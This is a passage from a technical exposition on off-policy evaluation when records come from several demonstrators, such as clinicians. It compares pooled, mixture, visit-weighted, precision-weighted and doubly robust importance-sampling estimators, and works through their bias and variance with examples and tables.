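In the two-step example, the always-L target has a mean pooled weight of 1.64. With 200 records the standard error of that mean is at most about 0.14, so the check would very probably expose the problem. But a mean near 1 does not clear the model. If the target plays L with probability $q_1$ at the first step and $q_2$ at the second, the mean pooled weight is

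$$1+0.64\,(2q_1-1)(2q_2-1)$$

The mean weight equals 1 whenever either probability is 0.5. For example, if a target flips a coin at the first step and plays L at the second, half of its trajectories are LL. The pooled weight of an LL trajectory is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the estimated share of LL is 0.41 × 2 = 0.82, even though the mean weight is 1. The evaluator can reduce the risk of missing this bias by also running the check on several invented policies, since the mean should be 1 for all of them.

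A mean weight below 1 is ambiguous because missing coverage also lowers the mean, even when the propensities are correct. The check is even less useful when trajectories are rare. Over ten steps, the alternating target's only trajectory appears in about 6 of every million records. With 1,000 records, the sample mean is therefore 0 more than 99% of the time, whether the evaluator uses the pooled weight of 1,024 or the correct weight of about 169,000.

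It may seem that dividing by the sum of the weights would repair the damage. For the always-L target it does, since 0.82/1.64 = 0.50. That target can produce only one trajectory, so a common error in its weight cancels. If the target plays L with probability 0.9, it produces all four trajectories, and their weights have different errors:

| Trajectory | True share under the target | Pooled estimate | Self-normalized pooled estimate |
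|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 0.81 | 1.328 | 0.942 |
| LR | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| RL | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| RR | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

After self-normalizing, the estimated shares sum to 1 but are still wrong. The error in the estimated return is small here, 0.503 instead of 0.51, because all the returns lie between 0.50 and 0.60. If only LL counted as a success, the estimate would be 0.94 and the true value 0.81. For the target that starts with a coin flip, self-normalizing has no effect in the long run, because that target's weights already average 1.

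### Pooling with the whole history

A single model loses the bias if its input is the whole history, as the previous section mentioned. To prove this for any number of steps, let

$$M_t=\sum_k\rho_k\prod_{u=1}^{t}b_k(a_u\mid s_u),\qquad M_0=1$$

so that $M_T$ is the denominator of the mixture weight. After the first $t-1$ decisions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the record comes from demonstrator $k$. The patient's responses cancel, as before, and leave

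$$\Pr(k\mid h_t)=\frac{\rho_k\prod_{u=1}^{t-1}b_k(a_u\mid s_u)}{M_{t-1}}$$

where $h_t$ is everything up to and including the state $s_t$. A sufficiently flexible model of the next action given $h_t$ converges to the demonstrators' propensities averaged with these probabilities:

$$\tilde b(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_k\Pr(k\mid h_t)\,b_k(a_t\mid s_t)=\frac{M_t}{M_{t-1}}$$

When we multiply over all the steps, each numerator cancels the next denominator:

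$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\tilde b(a_t\mid h_t)=\frac{M_1}{M_0}\cdot\frac{M_2}{M_1}\cdots\frac{M_T}{M_{T-1}}=M_T$$

This is why 0.5 × 0.82 gave the correct 0.41 for LL earlier. With a third step, the probability of L after two Ls would be about 0.89, and 0.41 × 0.89 gives 0.365, which is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³.

An evaluator who knows every demonstrator's propensities can compute $M_T$ directly, without fitting a history model, as Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) do in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

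When the propensities are unknown, the closest existing method is regression importance sampling, from *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019). It fits a model of the action given the state and the previous $n$ steps, and uses the fitted probabilities as the denominators of the importance weights. Hanna and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the behavior policy belongs to the class of models they fit. Their result is for one behavior policy that depends only on the current state. A mixture of demonstrators generally produces data like those from a single policy with memory, so a state-only model does not meet the condition.

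They also give a similar example. In a deterministic environment where every possible trajectory appears in the data at least once, a model that counts actions after each complete history recovers the target policy's value exactly. Models that use shorter histories generally do not, because the product of the single-action frequencies may not equal the trajectory's frequency in the data. With one memoryless demonstrator, this mismatch comes only from sampling and shrinks as the data grow, but with several demonstrators, part of it remains however much data there is.

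The amount of history the model needs depends on how quickly the demonstrator can be identified from past actions. For the always-L target over ten steps, the mean weight is 179 without any history, 2.08 if the model sees the previous action, and 1.08 if it sees the previous two. When the demonstrators are more alike, the bias is smaller, but the model needs more history to remove it. For example, if they play L with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, seeing the previous action lowers the mean weight only from 3.15 to 2.21, because one action is weak evidence of who is acting.

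*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a longer history in the behavior model lowers the variance of trajectory-weighted estimates in large samples but raises their bias in small ones. The paper's bound on that bias grows exponentially with the horizon. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing the length of the history by weighing the estimated variance against a penalty. But they assume that a state-only model can represent the true behavior policy, so their rule does not account for the permanent bias from mixed demonstrators. Applying it to pooled charts could result in a history that is too short.

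### Weighting visits instead of trajectories

The other way out is to stop weighting trajectories. If the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, a policy's value depends only on how often it visits each state and what it does there:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the average number of times the target would visit state $s$ in one trajectory, and $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ there. Let $\bar d(s)=\sum_k\rho_kd_k(s)$ be the corresponding average over the recorded trajectories. Rearranging the definition of the pooled model gives the number of times an average record contains a particular state and action:

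$$\sum_k\rho_k\,d_k(s)\,b_k(a\mid s)=\bar d(s)\,\bar b(a\mid s)$$

This is an exact identity, with no covariance left over, because it involves one decision at a time. Multiplying and dividing the value by it gives

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\bar d(s)\,\bar b(a\mid s)\;\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar b(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a),\qquad \omega(s)=\frac{d_\pi(s)}{\bar d(s)}$$

and so the estimate

$$\hat V_{\text{visit}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega(s_t^{(i)})\,\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}{\bar b(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)})}\,r_t^{(i)}$$

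Each reward is multiplied by one action ratio and one state ratio, however late it arrives. In the running example, everybody visits the only state twice, so $\omega=1$, and each L gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Records contain one L on average, and each L earns a reward of 0.25, so the estimate converges to 0.50. The same pooled model that gave 0.82 is the correct denominator here.

This approach is usually called *marginalized importance sampling*. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) explains that the method has this name because it uses shifts in the distribution of states at each step instead of a product of action ratios. The abbreviation MIS also stands for multiple importance sampling, and papers on several demonstrators may use it for either.

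*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves a general version of the fact behind the derivation. For nearly any policy, including one that draws a demonstrator at the start of each trajectory, there is a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state as often, on average, as the original does. The two policies can still produce quite different trajectories. The paper's example has one state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. The original policy continues exactly four times and then stops, so its episodes always have five steps. A memoryless policy that continues with probability 0.8 also continues four times on average, but its episodes vary in length. Laroche and colleagues add that the matching policy depends on the discount factor. If later rewards are discounted, the evaluator has to discount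 the visits in $\bar d$ and $\bar b$ in the same way.

Visit weights also relax the coverage condition. They can evaluate the earlier target that plays L in condition 1 and R in condition 2, even though one demonstrator produces only LL and the other only RR. Half of the decisions in condition 1 are L and half of those in condition 2 are R, so each decision that matches the target gets a weight of 2. The estimate then combines the first demonstrator's decisions in condition 1 with the second demonstrator's decisions in condition 2.

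That combination is valid only if the state captures any effect of the first action on the outcome in condition 2. Suppose that, in the running example, the only reward is 1 for playing L twice, and the state does not include the previous action. The always-L target is then worth 1. The mixture weight gives the correct estimate, 0.41 × 1/0.41 = 1, but visit weights give 0.41 × 2 = 0.82. Visit weights also give 0.82 for the target that flips a coin and then plays L, whose true value is 0.5. Using visit weights therefore replaces an assumption about the demonstrators with one about the patients, and if that assumption fails, the estimate can again be too high or too low.

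### Estimating the visit ratios

$d_\pi(s)$ depends on how patients would respond to the target policy, so the evaluator can't read it directly from the records. When there are few enough states to count, the evaluator can estimate the average reward and the frequencies of the next states for every state and action from everyone's charts combined. Starting from the recorded initial states, the evaluator works out step by step how often the target policy would reach each state. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this version doesn't require knowing the behavior policy, which may be missing because of poor record-keeping. The paper also describes this version as essentially the same as building an approximate model of the environment.

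Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the analysis to data in which each trajectory has its own behavior policy, possibly one that depends on earlier trajectories. A doctor who learns from past patients is one of their motivating cases. The leading term of their error bound is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}d_{\pi,t}(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2(s,a)}{n_t(s,a)}}$$

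up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d_{\pi,t}(s,a)$ is the target's probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$, $\sigma_t^2(s,a)$ is the variance of the value of the state that follows, and $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of times that combination occurs in the data. Only the total count matters. If 100 patients received L at some step, it makes no difference to the bound whether 90 of them were A's or 50.

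The proof by Madhow and colleagues represents each combination of step, state and action as a tape with the environment's responses already printed on it in random order. Whoever takes that action reads the next response and advances the tape. Demonstrators affect how far each tape advances, but not what is printed on it. Madhow and colleagues also show that good coverage on average is not enough when data collection adapts to earlier data. For any estimation method, there is a case with good expected coverage in which the error exceeds one half with probability greater than one quarter. Their guarantees therefore depend on the actual numbers of visits.

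### Pooled visits with no fixed end

The most direct study of pooling with visit weights is by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*. Their goal is the average reward per step over an unlimited horizon, where a product of action ratios would be hopeless. In place of $d_k(s)$ they use the share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends in state $s$ in the long run. Their method, *estimated mixture policy* or EMP, first fits the pooled policy $\bar b$ to all the data by maximum likelihood, without labels. It then looks for a state ratio $\omega$ that satisfies

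$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\omega(s')-\omega(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar b(a\mid s)}\right)f(s')\right]=0\quad\text{for every function } f$$

where the average runs over recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$. The equation is a balance condition: once the records are reweighted, the flow into each state has to match the time spent there. Chen and colleagues prove that the true ratio is the only solution, up to a constant factor. In practice the method searches for the $\omega$ with the smallest worst-case violation over a class of functions $f$.

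They tested EMP on a 5 × 5 taxi grid with 2,000 states, a 4 × 4 gridworld, a chain of five states, and a pendulum with continuous states and actions. For data from several unknown demonstrators, they compared it with three alternatives:

- separate EMP estimates for each demonstrator, combined in a plain average
- multiple importance sampling with the balance heuristic
- KL-EMP, a variant that replaces each demonstrator's share of the data with the share of states where that demonstrator is closest to the target

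EMP had a lower mean squared error than both the separate estimates and multiple importance sampling in all four tasks. KL-EMP improved faster as data accumulated and eventually outperformed EMP. Versions that used the demonstrators' exact propensities did consistently worse than versions that used fitted ones. Fitting also has this effect with a single demonstrator.

The comparison between EMP and the separate estimates comes closest to isolating the effect of pooling. The separate estimates use more information, since they require labels, but perform worse. Chen and colleagues explain this by noting that pooling implicitly applies the balance heuristic. It gives demonstrator $k$ the share $\rho_kd_k(s)b_k(a\mid s)/(\bar d(s)\bar b(a\mid s))$ of each state and action, so a demonstrator counts most where their records are most plentiful. However, a plain average is a weak baseline, and the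 experiments include no precision-weighted one. The success of KL-EMP also suggests that labels can still help.

The paper's further claim that the balance heuristic has the lowest variance of all possible combining weights is too strong in general. Kallus and colleagues point out that precision weighting sometimes does better for single decisions.

### Ratios for states and actions together

EMP still needs a fitted policy in the denominator. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) also removes that policy by estimating the ratio for each state and action directly, $w(s,a)=d_\pi(s,a)/d_D(s,a)$, where $d_D$ is the share of the data with that state and action and $d_\pi$ is the target's discounted share. The data can come from any number of unknown demonstrators, with or without memory. However, the data distribution must include every state and action the target would visit, and the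 ratio must be bounded.

The method starts from a function $x(s,a)$ chosen to minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d_D}\!\left[x(s,a)^2\right]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[x(s,a)\right]$$

For each state and action this is $\tfrac12d_Dx^2-d_\pi x$, which is smallest at $x=d_\pi/d_D$, the ratio we want. The difficulty is the second average, which runs over the target's own visits. Nachum and colleagues get around it by writing $x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the target would take there. Along a trajectory of the target, the successive terms cancel and only the first remains:

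$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\!\left[x(s,a)\right]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\nu(s_1,a_1)\right]$$

One can then estimate the whole objective from recorded transitions, initial states and the target policy's action probabilities. The method in *Black-box Off-policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Mousavi, Li and Liu, 2020) also does not require a single known behavior policy.

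More recent work uses the same mixture of visits to decide what further data to collect. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, combine existing logs with a limited number of new test runs. They choose the policy for those runs to minimize

$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

where $q$ is the visit distribution of the logs and the new runs together. $\Psi$ is 1 if the data match the target perfectly, and their bound on the mean squared error is proportional to $\Psi/n$. In the running example, $\Psi$ is 2 for the always-L target and 2 for the alternating one, at any horizon. The same sum over whole trajectories, with the mixture in the denominator, would be about 169,000 for the alternating target at ten steps.

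Adding history repairs the pooled model for trajectory weights, but it can increase the error of estimates based on visit weights when the state is already sufficient. Zhou and colleagues prove that the large-sample error of marginalized importance sampling never falls as the ratio includes more of the past, and it consistently rose in their simulations with CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. With the complete history, the ratio becomes a product of action ratios again, and the curse of horizon returns. An evaluator should therefore add to the state only the parts of the past that affect the patient's outcomes, and can leave out those that only identify the clinician.

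Estimated ratios also need checking before they go into a lower bound. The mean-weight test is less informative here, because *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* assumes that the candidate ratios average about 1 over the data, and checking a condition that the fitting already imposes cannot reveal an error. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), which uses DualDICE as a baseline and reports a self-normalized version of its estimate, found that some estimated ratios were negative. True ratios are never negative, and the concentration inequalities behind the lower bound require nonnegative weighted returns.

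## Variance when the propensities are known

For the always-L target, naive IPS, the mixture estimate and precision weighting all average 0.50, the correct value, over repeated data sets. They differ in how far a single estimate tends to fall from that value. The pooled model does not belong in this comparison because its estimate converges to 0.82.

In the running example only LL has a nonzero weight, and LL always returns 0.50, so each estimate is half its average weight. We can therefore compare the variances of the average weights, multiplied by the number of records $n$ so that they don't depend on the size of the data set.

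### The variance of each estimator

With own-propensity weights, the variance $\sigma_k^2$ of one of demonstrator $k$'s weighted returns is

$$\sigma_k^2=\sum_\tau\frac{\big(P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big)^2}{P_k(\tau)}-V(\pi)^2$$

Since the records are independent, the variances for naive IPS and for precision weighting are

$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{naive}})=\sum_k\rho_k\,\sigma_k^2,\qquad n\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{PW}})=\Big(\sum_k\frac{\rho_k}{\sigma_k^2}\Big)^{-1}$$

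If the return is set to 1, the variance is that of the importance weights. For the always-L target, this is 1/0.81 − 1, or about 0.235, for a record from A and 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 for a record from B. The variance for naive IPS is the average of the two, 49.6. Precision weighting gives B's estimate about 0.2% of the total weight, which reduces the variance to 0.468.

Mixture weights need one more quantity, because each demonstrator's records have a different average. Let $m_k$ be the average of $w_{\text{mix}}(\tau)G(\tau)$ over demonstrator $k$'s trajectories. Under fixed allocation,

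$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{mix}})=\sum_\tau\frac{\big(P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big)^2}{P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)}-\sum_k\rho_k\,m_k^2$$

A record from A has a weight of 2.44 with probability 0.81, which gives a variance of 0.916. A record from B has the same weight with probability 0.01, which gives a variance of 0.059. The two variances average 0.487.

| Estimator | n × variance of the average weight | Standard deviation of the estimated return, 100 records each |
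|---|---|---|
| Naive IPS | 49.6 | 0.249 |
| Mixture, random allocation | 1.44 | 0.042 |
| Mixture, fixed allocation | 0.487 | 0.025 |
| Precision weighting | 0.468 | 0.024 |
| A's 100 records alone | 0.469 | 0.024 |

The target is 0.05 worse than the demonstrators' average of 0.55. With a standard deviation of 0.249, naive IPS can't detect a difference of that size.

### How added data can do harm

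The last row of the table shows that an evaluator using own-propensity weights would do far better to throw away half the data. Suppose B's variance is $v$ times A's and B has $r$ times as many records. Comparing the two variances shows that naive IPS improves when the evaluator drops B if

$$v>2+r$$

In the example $v$ is about 422, so B's records would have to outnumber A's by more than 420 to 1 before including them lowered the variance. Adding a single record from B to 100 records from A raises the variance of the average weight about fivefold. In 99 cases out of 100 the new record has weight zero and lowers the average by 1%. In the remaining case it has weight 100 and nearly doubles the average.

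Agarwal and colleagues make the same point with a single-decision case. There are two equally common types of visitor and two actions. For each type, one action has a reward of 10 and the other has a reward of 1. The target picks the better action with probability 0.8, the first demonstrator with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9. With one record from each demonstrator, the variance of naive IPS is (252.81 + 4.27)/4 = 64.27. Dropping the first demonstrator's record lowers it to 4.27.

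The second demonstrator's data have an even lower variance than data from the target, which would have a variance of 12.96 per record. An ideal source would choose each action in proportion to the target's probability times the reward, so it would favor the high-reward action more than the target does.

Averaging propensities reduces the extra variance but doesn't eliminate it. In the same case, the mixture estimate has a variance of 12.43, about a fifth of the naive figure but almost three times the variance from the second demonstrator's record alone. Precision weighting gives a variance of about 4.2, slightly lower than using only the second record.

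The running example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a variance of 0.487 for the mixture and 0.469 for A alone. With mixture weights, B's records supply 1.2% of the estimate. This reduces the variance contributed by A's records from 0.469 to 0.458, but B's records add 0.029 because their contribution depends on an event that happens once in a hundred records.

Dropping a demonstrator can also increase the variance. For the target that plays L and then R, both demonstrators produce the needed trajectory with probability 0.09. The variance figure is about 10.1 for all three ways of using the full data, and dropping B doubles it.

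### What can be proved about the order

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture estimate never has a higher variance than naive IPS when every demonstrator covers the target. An earlier theorem by Veach and Guibas implied this only up to an extra positive term. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues compares the two parts of the variance formulas separately. It is written for single decisions, but it also works for whole trajectories because it uses only each action's probability under each source.

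The first part divides by a probability. The average of several reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average:

$$\sum_k\frac{\rho_k}{P_k(\tau)}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sum_k\rho_kP_k(\tau)}$$

For LL the two sides are 50.6 and 2.44. Naive IPS also subtracts $V(\pi)^2$, while the mixture subtracts $\sum_k\rho_km_k^2$, which is at least as large because the $m_k$ average to $V(\pi)$. With all returns set to 1, the subtracted terms are 1 and 1.95, so naive IPS gives 50.6 − 1 = 49.6 and the mixture gives 2.44 − 1.95 = 0.49.

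They also prove that precision weighting has the lowest variance of all estimators that give each demonstrator a constant weight. Naive IPS is one of these, so precision weighting is never worse. The ratio of the two variances for two demonstrators is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{PW}})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{naive}})}=\frac{(1+r)^2\,v}{(1+rv)(r+v)}$$

The gain is greatest when the demonstrators contribute equal amounts of data and their variances differ widely. With $r=1$ and $v=422$, the ratio is 0.0094.

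No such theorem can rank the mixture estimate against precision weighting, since each has the lower variance in some cases. Precision weighting has slightly lower variance in the running example. The mixture has lower variance in the earlier example with two types of patient if A now plays L with probability 0.9 and B plays L with probability 0.1. The target plays L for type 1 and R for type 2, so A matches it well on type 1 and badly on type 2, and B does the reverse. Their overall variances are therefore equal, and precision weighting reduces to naive IPS, with a figure of 4.56, compared with 1 for the mixture.

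Agarwal and colleagues checked the pattern on three labeling data sets, with 4, 6 and 14 possible labels. The reward was the number of correct labels. They trained the target on 35% of the training data, one demonstrator on 30%, and the other on 2% to 20%, so that the second demonstrator resembled the target to varying degrees. They also varied the ratio of the two demonstrators' record counts from 0.1 to 9. Because the trained models give explicit probabilities, they could compute the variances exactly instead of simulating them.

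Dropping the less similar demonstrator often reduced the variance of naive IPS, especially when that demonstrator was very different and had few records, as the rule $v>2+r$ predicts. Precision weighting did better than the mixture when the demonstrators differed greatly, but worse when they were more alike.

A practical weakness of precision weighting is that the evaluator has to estimate the variances. In those experiments the estimated weights performed almost as well as the ideal ones after a few hundred records, and Kallus and colleagues prove that the difference disappears in large samples. But rare events can make the variance estimates badly wrong. In the running example there is a 37% chance that none of B's 100 records is LL. All of B's weighted returns are then zero, and so is their sample variance, so B gets all the weight and the combined estimate is 0. An evaluator could avoid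 this by computing the variance of the weights from the known propensities where possible. Mixture weights require no variance estimates, and in this example they give an estimate with only 4% more variance than ideal precision weighting does.

### Fixed and random numbers of records

If chance decides who produces each record, the $m_k^2$ terms in the mixture's variance give way to $V(\pi)^2$, and the variance rises by

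$$\frac1n\sum_k\rho_k\big(m_k-V(\pi)\big)^2$$

In the running example, mixture weights average about 1.98 over A's records and 0.02 over B's. When 200 records are drawn at random, the number from A has a standard deviation of about 7, and each record from A in place of one from B raises the expected average weight by about 0.01. This random variation in the number of A's records adds 0.95 to the figure of 0.487, for a total of 1.44. Naive IPS doesn't have this increase, because its weighted returns have the same average whether the records come from A or B.

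The penalty applies when the denominator uses the intended shares of one half each. An evaluator who knows the labels can use the actual shares instead. Given the observed counts, the data then behave like data from a fixed allocation, and the variance is close to the lower figure.

### Adding a reward model

Kallus and colleagues found a way around the choice between mixture and precision weighting, again for single decisions. Their estimator adds a *reward model* $\hat q(s,a)$, which predicts the average reward for each action in each state:

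$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\bar b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)\right]$$

Here $\bar b(a\mid s)=\sum_k\rho_kb_k(a\mid s)$ is the demonstrators' average propensity. The second term is the model's prediction for the target policy, and the first term corrects this prediction by reweighting the model's errors on the recorded actions. With known propensities, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, as long as the evaluator fits the model on different records from those the model is applied to. If the model always predicts zero, the estimate equals the ordinary mixture estimate.

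They consider every estimator of this form, with any fixed reward model and with weights that may depend on the demonstrator. The class includes naive IPS, the mixture estimate and precision weighting. The lowest possible variance in it is $V^*/n$, where

$$V^*=\mathbb{E}_{\bar b}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar b(a\mid s)}\right)^{2}\sigma_r^2(s,a)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_s\big[v(s)\big]$$

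In the first term, $\sigma_r^2(s,a)$ is the variance of the reward once the state and action are known. In the second, $v(s)$ is the target's average reward in state $s$, so this term is the variation due to which patients happen to be in the sample. The estimator's variance equals $V^*/n$ when the reward model is exactly right. $V^*$ is also provably an *efficiency bound*. In large samples, essentially no estimator of any form that works across all problems of this kind can have a mean squared error below $V^*/n$.

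The demonstrator's identity doesn't appear in the formula. Own-propensity estimates vary partly because the data happen to contain more or fewer of the actions that matter, and this noise differs greatly between A and B. A perfect reward model removes it and leaves only noise in the reward. Given the state and action, the reward doesn't depend on who chose the action. The proof then applies the same inequality for averages of reciprocals, and the best weight is $1/\bar b$ for every demonstrator.

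If we treat the two steps of the running example as one action with four options, $V^*$ is 0. There is only one state and every trajectory has a fixed return, so a correct model gives the exact value. If LL instead returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, $V^*$ is 0.25/0.41, or about 0.61, while the mixture estimate and precision weighting both have an $n\operatorname{Var}$ of about 0.73.

Fixed allocation helps again when the reward model is inexact, as every real one is. The term in square brackets has the same average for every demonstrator if the model is correct, so randomness in how many records each one contributes adds no variance. These averages generally differ when the model is wrong, and random counts then add variance as they did for the plain mixture. Kallus and colleagues prove that fixed allocation never has higher variance than random allocation, whatever the model, and that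 only the correct model makes the two variances equal in every case.

Labels can therefore still help fit the reward model. Their preferred version chooses the model that minimizes variance within demonstrators instead of over all records together. In their experiments, which used fitted propensities, this lowered the error by up to 45%.

### The best correction without a reward model

A reward model is itself something that can go wrong, and a hospital with few charts may not trust one. Huh and Seo ask how low the variance can go without it. They start from the combining weights $\omega_k$ of multiple importance sampling and let them depend on the reward as well as the state, the action and the demonstrator. They then minimize the variance over all such weights that leave the estimate unbiased. The solution is the mixture estimate plus a correction:

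$$\hat V_{\text{opt}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w_{\text{mix}}(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i)+\sum_{k}\alpha_k\left(1-\frac{P_k(\tau_i)}{P_{\text{mix}}(\tau_i)}\right)\right]$$

In their setting, a record $\tau$ is one state, one action and one reward, and $P_k/P_{\text{mix}}$ is $b_k(a\mid s)/\bar b(a\mid s)$. That ratio averages 1 over the data, so the correction is a control variate with mean zero for any coefficients $\alpha_k$.

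The best coefficients solve a system of $K$ equations, one per demonstrator:

$$\sum_kT_{jk}\,\alpha_k=c_j,\qquad T_{jk}=\mathbb{E}_j\!\left[\frac{P_k(\tau)}{P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)}\right],\qquad c_j=\mathbb{E}_j\big[w_{\text{mix}}(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_j$ is an average over demonstrator $j$'s records. The matrix $T$ measures how much the demonstrators overlap, and the vector $c$ contains the averages called $m_j$ above. The evaluator can estimate both on one part of the data and apply the coefficients to another, in rotation, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

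For the weights in the running example, treating each trajectory as one draw, the system is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.78&0.22\\0.22&1.78\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_A\\\alpha_B\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.98\\0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

and its solution is $\alpha_A=1.125$ and $\alpha_B=-0.125$. After the correction, a record of LL counts 1.22 instead of 2.44, a record of RR also counts 1.22, and mixed records still count 0. The target would never produce RR, but those records carry information about the luck of the draw. Each demonstrator produces either LL or RR with probability 0.82, so the average is 0.82 × 1.22 = 1, as it should be. The variance times $n$ falls to 0.220, less than half the figure for precision weighting.

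Geometrically, solving the equations is a projection. The target's vector has an entry for each action, equal to the target's probability of taking that action times the action's average reward. Each demonstrator's vector contains its action probabilities. The solution is the combination of demonstrator vectors closest to the target's vector, with distances that give more weight to actions the demonstrators seldom take. The squared distance between the two determines how far the variance is above $V^*/n$. If that distance is zero, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound without a reward model.

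Huh and Seo tested the method on four classification data sets, with a reward of 1 for naming the correct class and 0 otherwise. The target policy was a trained classifier. In the main experiments, one demonstrator followed the classifier 95% of the time and the other followed it 5% of the time, and both otherwise chose a class at random. With known propensities, the new estimator had a lower error than naive IPS, the mixture estimate and precision weighting in all 92 configurations.

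The table gives some of the standard deviations over 200 trials, multiplied by 1,000. The ratio is the number of records from the demonstrator closer to the target divided by the number from the other demonstrator. OptDigits contains handwritten digits, and Letter contains printed letters.

| Data set and ratio | Naive IPS | Mixture | Precision | Huh–Seo | Mixture with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
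| OptDigits, 0.1 | 36.6 | 25.0 | 15.4 | 7.2 | 20.4 |
| OptDigits, 1 | 26.4 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| OptDigits, 10 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Letter, 0.1 | 21.2 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| Letter, 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The last column shows the estimator of Kallus and colleagues with a logistic regression as its reward model. It reaches the efficiency bound only if the reward model is correct, so an estimator without one can beat it when most records come from the poorly matched demonstrator. The ranking of mixture and precision weighting reverses in the last row, but the difference there is tiny.

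The design of these experiments favors the new method, however. Every demonstrator is a blend of the target and random choice, so a combination of any two demonstrators reproduces the target exactly. When the classifier is right most of the time, its reward is also nearly constant, and very little remains after the projection. There is no reason to expect two clinicians and a proposed treatment rule to be related in this way. The theorem still guarantees that the method is at least as good as the three baselines in large samples, but the gain could be much smaller than in the table.

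With 100 demonstrators and the 20,000 records of the Letter data, the method took only about 20 milliseconds, compared with 15 for precision weighting. Corrected terms can be negative, which is a larger concern for the lower bound than computation time.

### From single decisions to whole trajectories

The variance formulas at the start of this section hold for any horizon, because they use only the probability of a whole trajectory under each source. Precision weighting also works for any horizon because, as Lai, Zou and Song (2020) point out in *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, its formula is optimal for combining any independent unbiased estimates of the same value.

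They also let the demonstrators' weights differ by time step. In the running example, the variance of B's importance weights is 81 times that of A's for the first reward and 422 times for the second, so it makes sense to give B more weight at the start of a trajectory than at the end. Because rewards from the same trajectory are correlated, the best demonstrator weights depend on a covariance matrix for each demonstrator. With the true matrices, the variance is never higher than with constant weights.

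Estimating those matrices is harder than estimating single variances. Lai and colleagues tested both versions in a simulated recommender system, using half of the data to estimate the weights and the other half to estimate the value. With five demonstrators, both versions beat plain importance sampling, but the simpler one did best. They suggest errors in the estimated covariances were one reason. With one demonstrator, there was nothing to combine, so setting aside half of the data only made the estimate worse. They did not include mixture weights in the comparison.

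Huh and Seo leave sequences to future work, but their algebra doesn't require a single decision. The ratio $P_k(\tau)/P_{\text{mix}}(\tau)$ contains only the demonstrators' propensities, so an evaluator can compute the correction for whole trajectories. The 0.220 above comes from this calculation. The benefit shrinks quickly as the horizon grows, though. The next table gives $n$ times the variance of the average weight for the always-L target under fixed allocation.

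| Steps | Naive IPS | Mixture | Precision | A alone | Huh–Seo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.360 | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.6 | 0.487 | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 1.387 | 1.387 | 1.387 | 1.355 |
| 10 | 5 billion | 3.736 | 3.736 | 3.736 | 3.734 |

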